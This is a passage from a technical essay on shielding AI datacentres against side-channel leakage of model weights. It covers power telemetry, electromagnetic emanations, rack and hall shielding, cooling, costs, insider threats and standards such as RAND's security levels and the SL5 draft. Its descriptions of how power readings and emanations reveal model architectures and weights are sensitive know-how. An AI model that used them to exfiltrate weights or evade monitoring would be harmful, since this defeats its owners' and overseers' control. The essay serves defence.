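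Power readings taken through software can also undermine confidential computing. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes a RAPL attack on a model inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of the processor. The attackers worked out which ReLU units were active and used the pattern to extract the model's parameters.

Graphics processors also report their power use. *Energon*'s attack on the Nvidia A40 used only readings available to ordinary users, about seven per second. If a model runs 100 times a second, each reading covers about 14 runs. That is far too coarse to isolate a weight but enough to identify a type of model. Nvidia responded to the disclosure by saying that operators should disable these readings for confidential computing and for MIG, a feature that divides one card among several users. Nvidia's confidential mode separately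 disables the detailed performance counters that developers use.

The risk remains where operators leave power readings enabled. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (November 2026), Fu, Liu and colleagues used an unprivileged account to read the total power of a partitioned Nvidia A100. From these readings, they inferred the age of a simulated user whose earlier conversation had left traces in the model's internal memory. The attack required repeated requests and a service that let the attacker refer to the victim's session, so it would not work against every chatbot.

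Removing the readings altogether would weaken AI oversight. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine standard readings, including power draw, to detect hidden training runs without access to the model's weights or data. An operator can keep that ability by sending the readings to its own monitoring system and blocking customers' access to them.

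## Shielding an AI datacentre

An operator can shield each chip, each server, each rack or the whole building. A shield doesn't protect against a sensor inside it with the accelerator, so a smaller shield keeps out more people and devices. But a larger shield has fewer doors to look after per accelerator. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists as an open question whether the systems that hold weights need separation at the level of the rack, the room or the building.

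| Boundary | What has to cross it | What remains inside with the chip | Effect of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Hundreds or thousands of power and data connections | Anything hidden in the chip during manufacture | None, because the shield leaves with the chip |
| Server | Power, coolant, copper links to other accelerators | Circuit boards, the management controller and any implant in them | Most repairs open the lid |
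| Rack or row | Power, coolant, some air, optical fibre | All its servers, switches and power supplies | Most repairs open a door |
| Building | Megawatts of power, water mains, fibre, people, deliveries | Staff, contractors and every piece of equipment | Doors wear quickly, but most seams stay closed |

The chip's maker has to supply any shield on the package. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so an AI company has to ask for them while the maker is still designing the chip. A package shield also does not cover the voltage regulators or the power cable, and Maia and colleagues recovered a model's architecture from the cable alone.

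Shielding each server separately is difficult because so many copper cables connect to it. Nvidia's racks of 72 accelerators use more than 5,000 copper cables to link the accelerators, or nearly 300 for each of the 18 servers. Even if every cable is well shielded, 300 cables carrying unrelated data would together leak about 25 dB more than one.

Encrypting these links solves part of the problem. The SL5 standard requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send one another, which in TEMPEST terms turns the cables from red to black. But the cables would still need to be separated from the red circuits inside the case.

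A shield around the rack keeps this copper inside. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the usual layout, in which a link such as Nvidia's NVLink joins the accelerators within a rack and a separate high-speed network joins the racks. Operators can run the network between racks over fibre, which passes through a shield easily.

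### Cooling and powering a shielded rack

A rack of 72 accelerators draws about 130 kilowatts, too much to cool through a shield with air alone. The honeycomb vent described earlier, 30 centimetres square, lets through enough air to remove about 8 kilowatts of heat, so the rack would need 16 vents for intake and 16 for exhaust. Sixteen vents would cover more area than the front of the rack.

Liquid cooling makes the rack practical to shield. If water removes 115 kilowatts of heat and warms by 10 °C, the rack needs about 2.7 litres a second, which fits through a pipe 4 centimetres wide. Air then has to remove only 15 kilowatts, which requires two inlet vents and two outlet vents.

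However, the water-filled pipe lets waves through above about 0.5 GHz, and at that frequency a metre of water absorbs only about 10 dB. Splitting the flow among 18 metal tubes, each 1 centimetre wide and a metre long, would fix this. Waves below about 2 GHz could not travel along the tubes, and above that frequency the water would absorb well over 100 dB.

At 480 volts, the rack draws about 160 amperes on each of three phases. Filters for this current are ordinary products, but USACE advises running filters at half their rating for computer loads, so the rack would need filters rated for about 320 amperes.

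### Racks or a hall

A cluster that uses 100 megawatts contains about 770 such racks. If each rack needs 3 square metres of floor, including its share of the aisles, they fit in a hall 48 metres square. The table compares shielding that hall, assuming it is 5 metres high, with shielding every rack separately.

| | One hall | 770 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Metal surface | 5,600 square metres | 7,200 square metres |
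| Seams or seals | about 7 kilometres, mostly permanent | about 8.6 kilometres around doors |
| Power filters | 25 sets of 4,800 amperes, or 50 at half rating | 770 smaller sets |

Shielding the hall takes about as much metal as shielding the racks, but builders can weld the hall's seams once and leave them alone, while the racks' seals have to survive being opened. The hall still needs large openings for cooling. Removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second, which requires about 150 pipes of the 100-millimetre width that USACE allows, and as many again for the return.

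Price is unlikely to be the main drawback of shielding. If a rack costs $3 million, the cluster's hardware costs about $2.3 billion. Even at $10,000 per square metre of wall, floor and ceiling, a deliberately high guess, shielding the hall would add $56 million, or about 2.4 per cent. Slower construction and less convenient access are likely to be bigger drawbacks. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Among the measures for the two highest security levels, the experts disagreed most about those that would reduce productivity and make it harder to work together.

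### What the public plans ask for

The SL5 standard is the most explicit of the public plans. It divides a site into Red Zones, which may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Red Zones need radio shielding to stop signals leaving the perimeter and dedicated power conditioning to prevent power-line analysis. The standard requires all equipment to be wired and forbids windows unless safety codes require them. The systems that use the weights also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, which calls for 100 dB on power lines.

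The standard therefore calls for two boundaries, a shielded room and shielded racks inside it. Both are hard to specify from public documents. For the room, the standard refers to the 1992 laboratory test document whose limits the government blacked out. For the racks, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether full NSA 94-106 performance is necessary. They also leave open which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to, which would determine how much shielding it needs.

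The claim about power lines is too strong, because filters that meet NSA 94-106 would still let the slow swings of training through.

A builder could also wrongly assume that ICD 705 includes the shielding requirements of NSA 94-106. The SL5 standard takes its rules for Red Zones from ICD 705. In Compliance Magazine reports that some project documents describe facilities as meeting NSA 94-106 "as identified in" ICD 705, which does not mention NSA 94-106. An AI company whose contractor made this mistake could pay for a secure room that has no radio shielding.

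In RAND's 2024 report, Security Level 4 is less strict than Level 5 and requires protection against only "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". Devices that hold weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be in view of a window or be separated from an untrusted neighbour by only a thin wall. ModelSpy recovers model architectures through concrete, which suggests that avoiding thin walls is not enough to protect an architecture.

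For Level 5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence and refers to the technical rules for SCIFs, which do not guarantee radio shielding either. Its specific measures against side channels are random noise and time delays, which apply to the protected system's external connections and do not weaken the fields around the system.

RAND also describes a much smaller boundary, a sealed device that stores the weights, runs the model and has no way to output the weights. No such device existed when RAND wrote its report. RAND specifies a tamperproof case that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", although that standard has only four levels.

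According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel because the weights are so large and the channels so slow. RAND limits the data that may leave its isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month. At the earlier upper limit of 200 bits per second, a power feed could leak at most 65 megabytes a month, nearly 800 times less. However, a leak through the power feed would bypass RAND's requirement that several people approve each transfer.

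RAND is more concerned about keys. An attacker who recovers the key that decrypts the weights can steal the encrypted file and read all of it. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, about 12 billion times smaller than the 400-gigabyte model in the earlier example. Any shield therefore has to enclose the accelerators and also the processors and storage devices that handle keys.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed purpose-built Level 5 sites that only run finished models. In 2024, RAND had called Level 5 "currently not possible", but the new report argues that these sites can now be built with proven technology. They rely on strict partitions, mathematically verified components and data diodes, which let information through in one direction only. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

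Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached a similar design by removing every unnecessary step and feature from a secure datacentre. They chose minimal staff on site, restricted deliveries, no networking and a service that tolerates delays. Their slides do not mention emanations, but these choices would make a building much easier to shield, since each one means one less cable through the wall or a door that is used less.

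NIST's draft, published in July 2026, does not discuss emanations, TEMPEST or shielding. Guo and Tomlinson mention side channels when discussing shared hardware and the small management controllers that let staff operate servers remotely. They leave the building, its power and its cooling to separate work, so the omission may reflect how NIST divided the task. Still, an operator who followed this draft alone would have no guidance on leakage through fields or power lines. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that current standards in general "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls" outside classified sites.

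### Whether to build the shield now

Thiergart and colleagues argue that companies have to start early because they cannot add such facilities at short notice. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The floor, for example, has to be planned early because a shielded hall needs metal on all six sides, and nobody can lay and weld steel under 770 running racks.

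Jaikaran and Benson's points about distance, many machines close together and the ease of ordinary hacking are reasons to wait before shielding a datacentre. The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic support the point about hacking. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes adding defences to an existing datacentre, but for the purpose of stopping its owner from evading monitoring.

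Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND's advice allows for both positions. It recommends completing one security level before paying for the next, but says that a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should begin the slowest measures in parallel. RAND adds that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a shield does not compensate for poor network defence.

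A sensible compromise for a company designing a hall today is to do now only what would be very difficult later. It could lay a continuous metal floor, leave space at the walls for filters and pipe sections, connect the racks by fibre and choose a site with a wide guarded margin. It could add shielded walls, shielded doors and the filters later if the threat justified them.

### Does a crowd of chips hide a model?

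The earlier formula for traces can test the claim that running many machines at once provides protection. Suppose an antenna outside the building receives equally strong emissions from 1,000 accelerators, and the attacker wants a weight stored on one of them. If the other 999 do unrelated work and their noise dominates the recording, the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many traces, which is equivalent to 30 dB of shielding at no extra cost.

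Neighbouring accelerators add much less protection if the building is already shielded. Suppose that, before any shielding, one accelerator's noise at the antenna is as strong as all the noise from outside the building. Compared with attacking a lone, unshielded accelerator, 999 neighbours increase the number of traces an attacker needs by a factor of about 500, and a 40 dB wall increases it by a factor of about 5,000. Together they increase it by a factor of only about 5,500, because the wall weakens the neighbours' noise as well as the signal.

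The neighbours may also be running copies of the same model. If the attacker knows the inputs to just one copy, the other copies still act as noise. But someone who knows all the inputs, such as an insider with access to the training data, can use every copy. With 1,000 copies, the noise is 1,000 times as strong, but each second of recording contains 1,000 times as many uses of each weight. The two effects cancel, so the extra copies give no protection. If all the copies processed the same input exactly in step, their signals would reinforce one another, and the attack would need only a thousandth as many traces as with a single copy.

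A large model is also split across chips. In the earlier example, 32 chips share 200 billion weights, so each holds about 6 billion. If an antenna receives all 32 chips equally, the split only adds noise, because each weight is still on some chip in its true form and that chip gives off the same signal whenever it uses the weight. The attacker needs about 32 times as many traces as for one chip alone, but can search the same recordings for every chip's weights. Arithmetic masking protects far better because each part it creates is random on its own.

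The way the operator splits the model across chips affects how much a sensor beside one chip can reveal. Attacks recover a network one layer at a time. If each chip handles several complete layers, a sensor beside the first chip could collect the early ones, which Qaiss and colleagues found useful to a thief. If each chip instead handles a slice of every matrix, the sensor can reveal at most a thirty-second of the first layer. That is too little to calculate what enters the second layer, so the attacker can't continue without also reading the data passing between chips, which the operator can prevent by encrypting the links.

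These conclusions come from calculations, not measurements. They suggest that splitting a model is a real obstacle to an attacker with one hidden sensor, but only a weak obstacle to one with an antenna that picks up signals from the whole hall.

### Repairs every day

Hardware failures in the largest AI datacentres occur "daily, sometimes hourly", according to Guo and Tomlinson. With one failure an hour among 770 racks, technicians would open each rack about once every 32 days. That is less often than the US Army opened its test doors, which deteriorated within months. But with a front and back door on each rack, staff would have 1,540 doors to clean and inspect.

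If the shield surrounds the hall, up to 24 repair visits a day, plus deliveries and inspections, all go through a few doors. The SL5 standard already requires a mantrap, a small lobby with interlocking doors, at every entrance to a Red Zone. The mantrap could also serve as part of the shield if both its doors were shielded.

A rack has no lobby, so opening its door removes part of its shield. The operator can prevent a leak by stopping the rack and clearing its weights first. If each repair takes an hour, this keeps about 0.13 per cent of capacity out of use. The loss could be much larger during training, because one failed server can halt a run that has lasted weeks. Guo and Tomlinson recommend software that lets the surviving machines redo only the lost part of a step. Operators want such software for reliability, and it would also let them open a shielded rack without stopping the whole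 cluster.

A technician rushing a repair may run a temporary cable through an open door, which could undo most of the shielding. RAND wants Level 5 sites to forbid connecting outside devices to the isolated network even when a critical service has failed. Sites would have to be just as strict about makeshift openings in the shield.

### Sensors and people already inside

A room's shield cannot stop a sensor that arrives inside legitimate equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that American datacentres rely on Chinese factories for key components, and that many of these could be compromised for surveillance. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains and discourage companies from buying such components from China.

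The shield makes a hidden recorder less useful, because it blocks the recorder's radio as well as the accelerator's emissions. The recordings then have to leave by wire or fibre, or be carried out. At one failure an hour, more than 8,000 broken parts could leave a large site each year, and any of them might contain a recorder. Destroying failed parts on site would prevent recorders from leaving this way, though the operator might lose the maker's warranty on those parts.

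Inspection is the more direct defence. RAND calls for frequent searches, for example weekly, of every device in the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. Searching 770 racks weekly means searching 110 a day. If each rack takes two people an hour, this needs about 28 inspectors on eight-hour shifts every day of the year. Weekly searches would open each rack about four times as often as repairs do. If the racks are shielded, these searches for sensors that the shield cannot stop would add to the wear on its seals. Cameras and tamper seals inside the rack could reduce the number of openings.

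Dishonest staff are harder to exclude. Under the SL5 standard, anyone without the highest of five levels of clearance, including vendors, needs a continuous escort in a Red Zone. Two people with that clearance must be present at all times. The company would issue the clearances itself, because private firms cannot normally use the government's vetting system. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough against the most capable states.

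Two-person rules work best against acts that a colleague would notice, such as attaching a probe to a circuit board. They work less well against small faults in the shield, because a loosened bolt, a strip of paint under a gasket or a filter with one bad connection looks like ordinary wear. An insider could create such a fault and leave someone outside to record the emissions.

### After the acceptance test

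A company cannot easily tell when a shield has stopped working, because a worn gasket causes no change that people inside can see and an eavesdropper outside leaves no trace. Under the SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection.

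Shielding each rack separately makes undetected faults more likely because there are so many shields. If each rack has a 1 per cent chance of a badly closed door on any given day, about eight racks will be leaking at once, and the chance that every door is properly closed is less than one in 2,000. All the racks may hold the same weights, so an attacker who can get close to any of them can target the one that leaks most.

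Two moderate shields may be safer than one excellent shield. A 50 dB rack inside a 50 dB hall would give roughly 100 dB combined, provided the two are well separated, and if a rack door failed completely, the hall would still provide 50 dB. The operator could also test the hall continuously by using receivers outside it to monitor the accelerators' clock signals. A rise in these signals would reveal a leak long before the next annual inspection.

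The hardware in a datacentre changes faster than the building. A company may replace its accelerators every three to five years, and each generation can need more power, wider pipes and different racks. A package shield is discarded with the old chip, and a rack shield may not fit the next design. A shielded hall can stay, but each new pipe or power line needs another hole, a filter or tube, and a new test. Faster clocks also weaken the shielding at existing gaps, since doubling the frequency reduces the protection at any short slot by 6 dB.

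### Leased buildings

Many AI companies rent space, and a tenant controls neither the outer walls nor the land beyond them. A stranger may occupy the next room and could place a receiver a metre away. The tenant has no legal power to search that room, so it does not count as inspectable space. The protection that Jaikaran and Benson attribute to distance therefore applies only to companies that occupy a whole site.

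RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can meet even its Level 4 rules for isolating weights, although a more specialised one might. Any provider that does not put the customer's hardware in a separate room fails the eavesdropping requirement. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in shared datacentres among the users, the model's owner and the building's operator. A shield around the building protects all three from outsiders but leaves the model's owner exposed to the operator and to other tenants.

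A tenant that cannot alter the building can still shield its racks and take them when the lease ends. It would also need filters on its side of the landlord's power feed, and energy storage if it wanted to hide slow swings in its power draw from the landlord's meters. Welding a shielded room inside a rented hall gives better protection, but the landlord has to agree to new holes for pipes, limits on access and several months of construction. The tenant would also have to leave the room behind.
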